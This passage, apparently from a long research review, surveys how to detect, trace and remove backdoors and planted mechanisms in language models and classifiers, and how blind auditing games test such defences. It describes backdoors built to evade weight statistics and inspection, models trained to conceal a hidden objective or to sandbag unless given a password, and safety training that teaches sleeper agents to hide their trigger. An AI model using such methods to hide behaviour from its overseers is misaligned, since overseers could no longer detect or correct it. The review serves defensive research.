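2. Summarise each model's weights with a set of statistics, such as the size of the largest weights in each layer. These should not depend on the order of the neurons, because swapping two neurons together with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged.
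3. Train a simple classifier to separate the two groups.
4. Apply it to the suspect model.

The reference models take the most work to produce, and they have to resemble the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic that needs no reference models and ranks every token in the vocabulary using the weights alone. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger.

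The method failed when Khilar simulated an attacker who trained the model to keep this statistic low. The backdoor still worked every time, and the model's normal accuracy didn't change. But the trigger ranked first at one or more individual locations in each of these eight models, so a better way of combining the locations might recover it. The attacker also has to control the training process to add the necessary term to the loss. Someone who can only supply data might find it much harder to hide from this kind of test.

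### What the TrojAI programme found

The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity tested both approaches in a programme called TrojAI, which it announced in 2019 and started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. A public leaderboard let outside researchers take part. The test rounds covered image classifiers, language tasks, reinforcement-learning agents and, later, large language models. A second phase began in 2022 and added methods for removing backdoors.

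According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models for which the defender had a reference set. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation. Trigger reconstruction took far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models.

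Detectors often failed when the teams moved them from one kind of AI to another, and adapting them took substantial work. Differences in attention patterns may explain why. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attention concentrates on the trigger in backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model often used for classification. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, attention from the prompt tokens to the trigger was almost zero. A detector that looks for strong attention to the trigger might therefore work on BERT but miss the backdoors in these other models.

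Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. They argue that the number of possible inputs makes traditional methods computationally infeasible, and that attackers can use abstract concepts or the context of a conversation as triggers. Microsoft published its scanner less than two weeks after the date on their report, and its results suggest that Reese and colleagues were too pessimistic about short, fixed triggers. Nothing comparable exists yet for triggers based on meaning.

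### Reading activations with probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. It assumes that the model represents something relevant, such as the fact that it is about to misbehave, along a consistent direction. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on sleeper agents in 2024. Their method has four steps:

1. Write a few pairs of texts that differ in one respect. For example, both might ask whether the model is doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other.
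2. Record the model's activations for each text at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the "no" activations from the "yes" activations and average the results to get a direction, v.
4. Score each new prompt by v · a, where a is its activation, and treat a high score as a warning.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt on which the model was about to misbehave scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when the pairs of texts contained no information about the trigger.

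However, a probe can only score the prompts it is given. In the BERT models, for example, attention looked normal whenever the trigger was absent. A probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting it beforehand, unless the defender already has prompts that activate the backdoor.

The defender also has to choose the right thing to probe for. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A nine-token trigger makes the model switch from English to French. Attention heads in the first 10% to 20% of the layers combine the trigger tokens into one signal, which then passes through the middle layers in a direction unrelated to the model's usual representation of language. Language probes still classified the text as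 English well into the later layers, so a defender looking for signs of French would have missed the backdoor through most of the network.

A feature that responds to the trigger doesn't necessarily cause the behaviour, so defenders need to alter the feature and see whether the behaviour changes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study similar language-switching backdoors in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain features from the residual stream, the running lists of numbers that each layer updates, could suppress the switch. Activating some of the selected features could produce it without the trigger.

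### Finding a backdoor direction

If a single direction in the activations represents the trigger, a defender can study the backdoor by adding or removing that direction. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested this in image classifiers that split a picture into patches and process them like tokens. An extra summary token collects information from the patches, and the classifier uses it to choose the label. The method goes as follows:

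1. Take a set of clean images and make a second copy of each with the trigger added.
2. Record the activations for both copies at every layer.
3. Subtract the clean activations from the triggered ones and average over the images.
4. Add the resulting direction to the activations of new, clean images and check whether they get the attacker's label.

For layer l, the third step is

r = average of (a_triggered − a_clean)

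The researchers applied this to 33 models in which the original attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. The trigger produced the attacker's label for 97.7% of images on average. Adding the direction to every token of a clean image did so for 93.7%, and adding it to the summary token alone did so for 67.6%. When they removed the direction from the models' weights, the trigger's success rate fell to 6.7%. These results are good evidence that the direction accounts for most of the backdoor's effect.

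The direction also shows where the model detects the trigger. Fixed patterns, such as a patch in the corner, were recognisable in the earliest layers, but information about them reached the summary token later, usually over two or three layers. For one of the stealthier attacks, this happened around the fifth or sixth of twelve layers on all three image datasets.

Karayalçin and colleagues say the method is not meant as a defence, because it requires the trigger. It could still help a defender who has recovered a trigger by other means and wants to know how the model processes it. They also propose a separate way to detect some stealthy backdoors from the weights alone.

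### What changes when the target is a mechanism

To see how these methods might fare against a mechanism-targeted attack, suppose the fraudster has succeeded and the invoice classifier now approves any invoice with an order number.

| Method | What it assumes | Does this hold for the invoice classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | A small change to any input produces one output | Largely. Adding an order number changes "hold" to "approve" |
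| Searching for memorised poison | The model repeats distinctive poisoned text | No. It doesn't generate text, and the poison was genuine |
| Weight classifier | Poisoned models have different weights from clean ones | Doubtful. Honest data can lead to the same rule |
| Probe | The defender knows what to probe for | Only if someone thinks of the order-number rule |
| Backdoor direction | The defender can add and remove the trigger | Only if someone thinks of it, and a good classifier might represent order numbers too |

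Trigger reconstruction works better here than one might expect because the wrong rule depends on one small, visible feature. Other mechanisms have no such feature. For example, the two bracket rules differ in how they treat the order of the whole string, and a change to the induction circuit would affect many kinds of text without producing any fixed output.

Clean models also learn bad rules, which Reese and colleagues call "natural Trojans". They give the example of a model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. A detector that finds one has found a real weakness, but the defender can't conclude that anyone planted it.

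Suppose 70% of classifiers trained on clean invoices learn the order-number rule, and poisoning raises this to 100%. Finding the rule in one classifier then multiplies the odds of poisoning by only about 1.4. If the company retrains the classifier ten times on the suspect data and gets the rule every time, the odds rise by a factor of about 35. But if clean invoices produced the rule only 5% of the time, finding it in a single classifier would raise the odds by a factor of 20. The strength of the evidence depends on how often clean invoices produce the rule, which the company can learn only by training reference classifiers on data it trusts. It should repair the classifier either way, since the rule approves false invoices.

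### Comparing circuits with reference models

A planted mechanism may also use components that have an ordinary function. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied language-switching backdoors in Gaperon models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. The heads that process the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally represent the output language. Their Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, was between 0.18 and 0.43. Two lists of 20 heads would share between 6 and 12 heads at those values.

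A defender who simply listed the important heads might therefore see nothing strange. They need to compare what the heads do, which would involve these steps:

1. Choose a task in which a planted mechanism would matter, and collect inputs for it.
2. Switch off components in the suspect model and in several reference models, both singly and in groups, and record the effect on the task.
3. Match components by their function, not their position.
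4. Compare the suspect model's differences from the reference models with the differences among the reference models themselves.
5. For any component that stands out, find the inputs that activate it most and check whether changing it alters the output.

Each step uses an established technique, but nobody has published a test of the whole procedure against mechanism-targeted poisoning. The procedure would probably work best on a model with one narrow task, such as approving invoices, because a language model can do so many tasks that its developer may not think of the right one to test.

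The comparison is easier if the suspect model started from a trusted checkpoint, because most components will have stayed in the same place and there is less need to match them by function. The defender can compare the model with that checkpoint, as Kowal and colleagues did when they looked for features that appeared after poisoning.

### Designing tests on which rival mechanisms disagree

An out-of-distribution test can identify a wrong rule without any knowledge of the model's internals, as long as the wrong and right rules give different outputs on the test inputs. Suppose that in the invoice company's data, registered suppliers also use a few familiar layouts and other senders don't. Then a third rule, "approve if the layout is familiar", also fits the training data. Two kinds of test invoice are enough to tell all three rules apart.

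| Test invoice | Register rule | Order-number rule | Layout rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered supplier, no order number, familiar layout | Approve | Hold | Approve |
| Unregistered supplier, order number, familiar layout | Hold | Approve | Approve |

Each rule gives a different pair of answers. More generally, if k rules give yes-or-no answers and every two of them differ on some kind of input, the defender needs at least log₂ k kinds of input to tell them apart, and never more than k − 1. For eight rules, the defender would need between three and seven.

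A real classifier may follow a mixture of rules, or follow the wrong one only occasionally, so the company should test many invoices of each kind. If the wrong rule changes the answer on 1% of them, testing 299 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

The hard part is thinking of the rival rules. Training several models on the same data and searching for inputs on which they disagree can reveal rules that nobody has thought of. But successful poison might push every model towards the same wrong rule, so that they all agree. At least some of the models should therefore train on data from a different, trusted source. As with reference runs, the developer of a large language model could afford this only with much smaller versions.

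### When a backdoor is provably undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no practical inspection can find certain backdoors. They define a backdoor as two algorithms. One trains a classifier and produces a secret key, and the other uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives it the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem) can distinguish these classifiers from normally trained ones with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

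They have two main results, each of which depends on a standard assumption in cryptography:

- If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect by querying the classifier.
- If certain problems about lattices are hard, then one particular training procedure, called random Fourier features, has a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect even with full access to the classifier's weights and training data.

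The first result uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes the answer if it is. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so a tester will practically never come across one. The theorem doesn't rule out detecting the extra component by examining the weights.

The second result covers that case, but only for a simple network with one hidden layer. Its classifier computes the sign of

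Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input. Training sets the weights wᵢ, while the gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers that never change. The attacker chooses the gᵢ so that they look random but have a hidden regularity, which makes gᵢ · k close to a whole number plus a half for a secret key k. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer. Detecting the regularity without the key would mean solving the lattice problem.

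Neither result settles what an attacker can do with data alone. In the first, the attacker edits the model directly. In the second, the attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. An attacker who can only publish web pages or send invoices cannot do either. Both constructions therefore fail against a developer who trains their own model and generates their own random numbers.

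Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral methods can pick up their traces. They did not prove this, and spectral signatures have since performed badly against the poison in *Phantom Transfer*. No one has proved that a defender can always detect a data-only attack, or that an attacker can always hide one. The second construction leaves the hidden layer at its random starting values, whereas developers normally train every layer. It is not known whether the backdoor could survive training of the hidden layer.

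The theorems matter most to someone who buys or downloads a model from a party they don't trust. Inspection can't certify that such a model is free of backdoors, however good the methods become.

### How much interpretability can contribute

A defender wouldn't need to guess at rival mechanisms if researchers could list everything a model computes. Anthropic's interpretability team pursued something close to this for years, aiming to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In December 2026 the team announced a change of direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

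In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that earlier networks looked tangled mainly because of fixable problems in their design and in the tools used to study them. If this is right, comparing a suspect model with a reference model should become much easier, although recognising a planted circuit among thousands of ordinary ones would still take more than understanding single neurons.

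Tools that translate a model's activations into text have made faster progress. One such tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), consists of two copies of a language model trained together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. A better reconstruction means the description carried more information about the activation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

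Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitors on its deployed models, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. One reason for caution is that their training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

Like probes, these tools show only how the model processes the prompts a defender tries, so they may miss a circuit that responds to one company's name if no test prompt contains that name.

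## Tracing and removing a planted mechanism

Suppose the invoice company discovers that its classifier has approved an invoice from an unregistered supplier, apparently because the invoice had an order number. The company needs to confirm the fault and find the training data that caused it. It can then either repair the classifier or retrain it from a checkpoint saved before the bad data took effect. It needs to trace the data first because the amount of retraining depends on when the data entered training, and the retrained model may learn the same fault if the data is still in the training set.

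### Confirming the fault

One wrong approval could be a chance error. The company should keep untouched copies of the classifier, the data and the training logs, then test the classifier on pairs of invoices that differ only in whether they have an order number. If adding the number regularly turns "hold" into "approve", the error is not due to chance. The company should also run the pairs through its reference classifiers, because if those make the same mistake, the error may not come from an attack.

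A developer whose language model runs commands on users' computers should limit the damage while the investigation is still under way. Hu and colleagues recommend controls on the commands, such as running the agent in an isolated environment, allowing only listed commands, and asking a person to confirm risky ones. The developer can use these controls without knowing the trigger.

### Tracing a wrong output to its data

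*Delta-Influence* (2024) reports that influence scores often fail to identify the poisoned images in an image classifier's training data. These scores estimate how much each training example contributed to a wrong output, so that defenders can delete the examples with the highest scores. Li, Li and colleagues tested EK-FAC and TRAK, two established ways of approximating influence functions in neural networks. EK-FAC found only a few of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged many clean ones, so deleting the flagged images left the attack working and made the classifier less accurate.

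Their own method, Delta-Influence, measures how the scores change when the defender breaks the link between the misclassified image and its wrong label. It has five steps:

1. Take one test image that the attack causes the model to misclassify.
2. Make several altered copies, each with a random label and an ordinary distortion such as blurring or rotation.
3. For every training image, calculate how its influence on each copy differs from its influence on the original.
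4. Flag the training images whose influence falls sharply for nearly all the copies.
5. Remove the effect of the flagged images, for example by retraining without them.

For training image z, test image t and alteration g_j, the change is

Δ_j(z) = I(z, g_j(t)) − I(z, t)

Here I(z, t) is how much giving z extra weight would reduce the loss on t with its given label. A poisoned image supports the wrong label, so its influence drops when the label changes. The influence of clean images mostly changes less and in no consistent direction.

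A single alteration is a weak test, but combining several can make it much stronger. Suppose a dataset has 125 poisoned and 49,875 clean images, and each alteration makes a clean image's influence fall past the threshold 20% of the time. A single alteration would wrongly flag about 10,000 clean images. If the defender makes ten alterations and requires a large fall in at least nine, the expected number of false flags drops to 0.2. If each alteration catches a poisoned image 95% of the time, the defender would find 91% of the poison. This calculation assumes that the alterations give independent results, which is optimistic because they all start from the same test image.

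Li and colleagues tried three kinds of attack, one of which left every label correct. They used two datasets of 50,000 images each and poisoned between 125 and 500 images. Delta-Influence led to the best removal in every setting, ahead of five other detection methods, including activation clustering and spectral signatures. However, the researchers chose the thresholds using a validation set, and a real defender may have no known examples of the poison to tune on. They also tested only image classifiers.

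Delta-Influence would probably be less useful against the fraudster. Honest invoices with order numbers also support the order-number rule, so their influence would fall too when the company changed the label to "hold". The method might identify the data that supports the rule without showing who planted it. The company would then have to compare the average scores of different suppliers.

An attacker who can alter the model may also be able to mislead the investigation. In *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2026) changed influence scores as they wished by making small changes to simple classifiers.

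### Tracing a trait that no document shows

Delta-Influence starts from a known wrong output. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) presents GradDiff, a method that identifies the planted trait when the defender doesn't know what the poison has taught the model. The paper uses data that Draganov and colleagues created for *Phantom Transfer*.

The detailed results come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), published on an AI-written news site. The researchers used 4,000 poisoned responses, each paired with a clean one. Gemma 3 12B generated the responses and was trained on them. For the four targets (the UK, Catholicism, Reagan and Stalin), GradDiff produced the labels "British spelling", "devotional language", "US politics" and "Soviet history". These are themes rather than names, but a developer could use them to choose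 questions for the model. A competing method, ActDiff, produced labels less clearly related to the targets.

The researchers then assumed that the defender knew the trait and tried several ways of choosing which poisoned responses to replace with their clean partners. MAGIC is an existing method for estimating the influence of training examples, and SwapMagic is their new version of it. They also reversed the test by putting poisoned responses into a clean dataset. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned the target, which was 63% before any replacement.

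| How they chose the responses | After replacing 1% of the poison | After poisoning 50% of a clean dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| Language-model judge | 54% | 5% |
| At random | 61% | 0% |

Replacing the right 40 or so responses therefore halved the effect. The same ranking showed which responses would plant the trait most effectively, so an attacker could use it too.

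The zero in the bottom row suggests a simpler defence. Replacing a random half of the responses in a poisoned dataset with clean ones gives the same mix as poisoning a random half of a clean dataset. A developer who had clean versions of all the responses could therefore have removed this trait by replacing half of them at random. Tracing is more useful when clean replacements are scarce.

Most developers won't have a clean counterpart for each suspect document, although they could create one by asking a trusted model to answer the same prompt. Barlark also reports that the methods were slow and expensive to run, and that the researchers consider *Phantom Transfer* an unrealistically favourable test.

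### Retraining from an earlier checkpoint

The main advantage of retraining is that the developer doesn't have to understand the planted mechanism, though they do have to remove enough of the poisoned data first. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a random half of the poisoned images before retraining failed to stop even a simple attack, while removing all of them succeeded.

A developer who plans to retrain can delete some clean data along with the poisoned data without much harm. Li and colleagues compared several unlearning methods, which try to remove the effect of chosen training data from a model. Some of these push the model away from the flagged examples or weaken the parameters most associated with them. They worked when the flags were accurate, but the model lost a lot of accuracy when many flagged examples were clean. False flags did much less harm when the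 model was retrained from scratch or trained further on the remaining data. If tracing points to one supplier or website, it therefore makes sense to drop everything from that source before retraining.

How much training the developer must redo depends on when the poison entered. If it came in a post-training dataset, the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat only post-training, which took about 6% of the total computing time in the 4-billion-parameter runs of Hu and colleagues. But if 250 poisoned documents are at random positions in the pretraining data, the first appears on average after 0.4% of the run, so returning to a clean checkpoint would mean starting almost from the beginning.

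A later checkpoint might be clean enough. Souly and colleagues found that their gibberish backdoor began to work after the model had seen a certain number of poisoned documents, and that 100 were too few. With 250 documents spread evenly through the data, a checkpoint 40% of the way through would have seen about 100. The developer could remove the remaining poison and continue training from that checkpoint, which would save 40% of the computation. This is risky because the model might already have learned part of the association without showing it, and other attacks might need fewer documents.

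Retraining also doesn't fix the gap in the data that made a mechanism-targeted attack possible. The order-number rule fits the company's data even without the fraudster's invoices, so whichever option the company chooses, it needs to add invoices on which the two rules disagree.

### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

A less demanding option is to keep training the poisoned model on clean data and hope that the planted behaviour disappears. Souly and colleagues tested this on the backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Its success rate was close to 100% just after poisoning, but slowly fell as they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

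How quickly the backdoor weakened depended on how Souly and colleagues had planted it. They varied how often batches contained poison and how much of each such batch was poisoned, then tracked three of the resulting backdoors during clean training. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a defender can't safely extrapolate from an early decline. With only three cases, they draw no conclusion about which planting methods make a backdoor last.

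*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), mentioned earlier, showed that backdoors can survive safety training. It also found that training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor from ordinary tests.

The October 2026 experiments by Hu and colleagues are more relevant to an outside attack because only the pretraining data was poisoned. The team measured the backdoor after each of three clean post-training stages: training on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model with 0.1% of its pretraining data poisoned. As before, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the harmful command.

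| After which stage | Naturally occurring trigger | Inserted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Preferences | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate was low immediately after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. It rose when the first stage of post-training taught the model that format. A developer who tested only the pretrained model might have concluded that it was safe, then made the backdoor more effective by training the model on clean data.

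Larger models also retained the naturally triggered backdoor better. After all three stages, its success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. A repair that works on a small copy may therefore fail on the full-sized model.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different attacks and different kinds of clean training. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data soon after a concentrated batch of poisoned data, whereas Hu and colleagues scattered their poisoned data throughout pretraining and then ran a much shorter post-training. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training can teach a model to use its tools without contradicting what it learned from the poisoned data.

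Training corrects a mechanism only if the mechanism increases the loss on the training data. If a trigger never appears in clean data, the planted response causes no errors there and fades only as a side effect of other changes. Chhabra and colleagues restored GPT-2's indirect-object circuit quickly because they had thousands of examples that directly contradicted the damaged behavior. In the invoice case, training on more of the company's usual invoices could even strengthen the wrong rule, since it gives the right answer on all of them.

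### Steering and pruning

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs by adding a chosen direction to its activations. It needs no retraining, so it suits someone who has only a downloaded model. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (November 2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse requests. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosts more than 9,000 with that word in their names, mostly uploaded by individuals who could have added a backdoor at the same time.

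They first built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's earlier work on detecting sleeper agents with probes. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single setting turned off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction calculated from the trigger did better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger and, as Qin and colleagues found, may not be able to recover it.

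A direction that detects a backdoor therefore doesn't necessarily control it. A direction's effect can also change with its strength or when it is combined with another direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering direction that made a language model perform four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. In another test, two directions that each produced one task produced an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt optimised the directions to do this, so the experiments don't establish how often it happens by accident. Still, a defender should test a steering repair at the exact strength they plan to use, along with any other steering applied at the same time.

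Karayalçin and colleagues nearly eliminated backdoors from image classifiers by removing one direction from the weights, though they needed the trigger to find that direction. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* reports that steering directions for removing backdoors from one model can work in another after researchers learn a mapping between the two models' activations. A defender might therefore reuse a repair, but someone still has to find a direction that works in the first model.

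Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose Locphylax, a method that doesn't require the trigger. The defender plants a known backdoor in the suspect model. The internal representations of the known and unknown backdoors then tend to cluster together, and the method uses this to remove both. The method might not work against the order-number rule, which operates on ordinary invoices and may not resemble a backdoor internally.

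Pruning removes components from the model, usually by setting their weights or outputs to zero. A defender can switch off each attention head or neuron in turn and look for those whose removal most reduces the planted behaviour while least harming the model's other behaviour. This works best if the planted mechanism uses components that the rest of the model's behaviour doesn't depend on.

A planted mechanism often shares components with the model's useful functions. In the Gaperon models, many of the heads that processed the planted trigger also helped represent the output language. Comparing individual neurons, Shone and Dunlap (2026) likewise found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired during pretraining. Removing such a component would also remove its useful function. Pruning can also fail when several heads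 can substitute for one another, because removing one may have little effect on the planted behaviour.

### Choosing data that weakens the mechanism

Another possible repair is to use patterning in reverse, choosing data that would weaken the planted structure. The defender has two advantages over an attacker, a model that already contains the mechanism and the ability to raise or lower the weight of any example.

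The calculation also shows why a mechanism that shares components with useful abilities is costly to remove. Suppose the response matrix has two rows, one for the planted structure and one for a useful one. The defender wants to reduce the planted structure by one unit and leave the other unchanged:

dh = χ† dμ, with dμ = (−1, 0)

If both rows have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c, the smallest data shift that achieves this has size

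‖dh‖ = 1/√(1 − c²)

When the structures respond to unrelated data, c is 0 and the shift has size 1. The size rises to 2.3 when c is 0.9 and to 7.1 when c is 0.99. If the two rows are identical, no data shift can change one structure without the other. The defender could ignore the useful structure and make a shift of size 1, but that would also reduce the useful structure by c units. The linear approximation is also least reliable for large shifts.

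Earlier patterning experiments suppressed induction heads and reduced a reward model's preference for long answers, which suggests that patterning could also remove a planted mechanism. However, in all of these experiments the researchers trained a new model on the modified data rather than continuing to train one that already contained the unwanted mechanism, which may be harder to change once it has formed. No published study has used patterning to remove a mechanism planted by an attacker. *GhostBusters* comes closest, since its swaps reduced a planted trait, but it measured what the model said rather than a chosen structure inside the model.

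The invoice company can add invoices on which its two rules disagree, so it doesn't need patterning. Patterning would be more useful to a developer who can measure a suspicious structure but can't work out which inputs would expose it.

### Why normal outputs don't prove that the mechanism has gone

A repair may remove a planted mechanism, or it may only stop the mechanism from affecting the outputs the defender tests. For example, a repaired invoice classifier could still contain the order-number rule, along with a second check that holds invoices resembling those in the repair data. It would pass the company's tests but still approve a false invoice with a layout that wasn't in the repair data.

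Shone and Dunlap found something similar in publicly available models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some seemed to work through a mechanism like a backdoor. These methods were designed to remove knowledge, not planted circuits, but in both cases a defender who relies on the model's answers could mistake hiding for removal.

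The difference matters because later training can bring a hidden mechanism back into use. In the agents that Hu and colleagues trained, the backdoor seemed almost inactive until clean post-training made it visible. Evidence that a model has been repaired therefore needs to be stronger if someone else will fine-tune the model than if it will stay as it is.

### Checks to run after a repair

The defender should keep the faulty model and compare it with the repaired one and a clean reference model. The following checks cover both the outputs and the internals:

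1. **Repeat the failing tests many times, then write new ones.** In the weakest successful attack by Hu and colleagues, the harmful command appeared in 22 of 32,000 attempts. If attempts are independent, a tester would need about 4,400 triggered attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. New tests should include inputs unlike those used in the repair.
2. **Measure the mechanism itself.** If the alarm came from an unusual head or response pattern, check whether it has returned to the range seen in clean reference models. Also switch off groups of components in case another head has taken over the same function.
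3. **Compare with a sham repair.** Apply a random steering direction of the same strength, or replace the same amount of data at random. If the sham works equally well, the defender hasn't shown that the repair targeted the right thing.
4. **Read the model's written answers.** Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to longer answers. Test any useful ability that shares components with the planted mechanism especially carefully.
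5. **Try to bring the fault back.** Train copies of the repaired model and the clean reference on small amounts of the suspect data. If the repaired copy relearns the fault from far fewer examples, part of the mechanism probably remains.
6. **Test again after every later stage of training.** Include a stage that uses the conversation format and tools of the finished product, as a backdoor may not show itself without them.
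7. **Keep monitoring the model in use.** *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a way to find and monitor behaviours introduced by fine-tuning, using the differences between the model's weights and those of its base model. It doesn't require the fine-tuning data, but it can't help if the base model already contained the mechanism.

It is reasonable to run a general backdoor scan as well, but *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports poor results for such scans, so a clean one is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. If the repaired model fails any check for the planted behaviour, the developer should return to an earlier checkpoint instead of adding another repair.

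## Testing whether the defence works

Nobody has reported a mechanism-targeted attack in the wild, so defenders have to test a defence by staging attacks and counting how many it catches. They usually run a blind test, in which one team prepares clean and altered models and a second team tries to tell them apart without knowing how the first team made them.

### Designing a blind test

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, give unusually full rules for such a test. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on an evaluation than one could. Their red team prepared five language models. Two of them underperformed on some evaluations unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were benign. The rules covered detections, false alarms and cost:

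- Each altered model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one evaluation, so that there was a real difference to find.
- The benign models could not score more than 5 points below the models they came from. They could have odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to tempt the defenders into false alarms.
- The defenders had 160 person-hours, then another 80 in which they could also train the models.
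- To win, they had to give every altered model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign one at most 50%, with evidence that a referee could follow.

Without the benign models, a team could win by flagging everything.

Clean data can also produce the wrong rule, so a test for mechanism-targeted poisoning must further distinguish how a classifier was trained from which rule it learned. If the invoice company staged a test, its red team would have to record both for each classifier.

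| Training data | Rule learned | Does the classifier need repair? | Was there an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Register | No | No |
| Clean | Order-number | Yes | No |
| Poisoned | Register | No | Yes, but it failed |
| Poisoned | Order-number | Yes | Yes |

A defender who flags the second classifier is right about the rule but wrong about the attack, so the company should score those two judgements separately. All four classifiers would do about equally well on ordinary invoices held back from training.

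The red team should also get a round in which it knows the defence. Khilar's weight statistic, for example, failed only after a simulated attacker trained against it. In a test of data poisoning, though, the red team should be able to change only the data.

The number of models tested limits what the company can learn. To conclude with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, it would have to test 59 clean classifiers and get no false alarms. It could afford to train that many small classifiers, but not that many large language models.

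Testing a single part of the defence takes fewer resources than testing all of it. *AI Integrity* recommends planting known-bad samples that the data filters should catch, which would reveal a filter that someone had sabotaged. Passing this test shows only that a filter catches that kind of sample.

### What the auditing games found

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game of this kind at Anthropic in 2025. They gave a language model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. They also trained the model to conceal its objective, which was to exploit these supposed preferences. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had its weights and a sample of its training data found the objective, but the fourth, which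 could only query the model, did not.

Access to the data probably made much of the difference. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game, and interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. But some of the training documents described the false beliefs openly, so a search could find them. Data aimed at a model's internal mechanisms might contain nothing comparable.

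A newer method compares the fine-tuned model's token probabilities with those of the original model. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that the method found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs in an open replication. The results depended on the text it used. With Spanish text, it found colour words, which matched a false belief about answers in Spanish.

The 2025 game had no benign models, so it couldn't measure false alarms. When Taylor and colleagues included benign models, the defenders were right about only one model in five after the first 160 hours. They gave all three benign models a probability of sandbagging above 90%, and the only model they judged fit to deploy was in fact sandbagging. Once they could train the models, they were right about two in five, still slightly worse than guessing.

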